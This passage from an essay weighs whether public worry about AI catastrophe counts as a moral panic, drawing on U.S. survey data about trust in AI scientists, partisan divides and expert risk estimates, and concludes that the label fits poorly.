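Concern about extinction doesn't fit the volatility of a moral panic well, since it fell after 2023 but then recovered. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found steadier feelings about AI more generally in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They surveyed about 1,600 American adults in February 2024 and about 1,700 in February 2025. In both years, people rated AI scientists lower than scientists in general, especially on whether their work avoids unintended consequences. The overall ratings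 did not change significantly, even though more Americans had begun to use AI. Walter and colleagues conclude that the negativity is "more than just a passing moral panic".

The study also found little political division. On a five-point scale, liberals' and conservatives' ratings of AI scientists differed by 0.28 points in 2025, compared with 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. The party divide over extinction that YouGov reported in September 2026 may therefore be fairly new. But the study covers only one year, and its questions were about scientists, not catastrophe. It is evidence that distrust of AI lasts, which does not show that the distrust is justified.

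When people call something a panic, most mean that the reaction is out of proportion to the risk, which is the hardest feature of a panic to establish. Some experts are more certain than the evidence allows. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. But the American public's overall response has been mild. In mid-2026, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. For that to be an overreaction, the risk would have to be very close to zero.

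Of the marks of a moral panic, only the first, concern, clearly applies to AI. Hostility and consensus apply in part, and volatility hardly applies. Nobody has shown that the concern as a whole is out of proportion to the risk. "Moral panic" is therefore a poor description of public concern about AI catastrophe, though it may fit some of the headlines.
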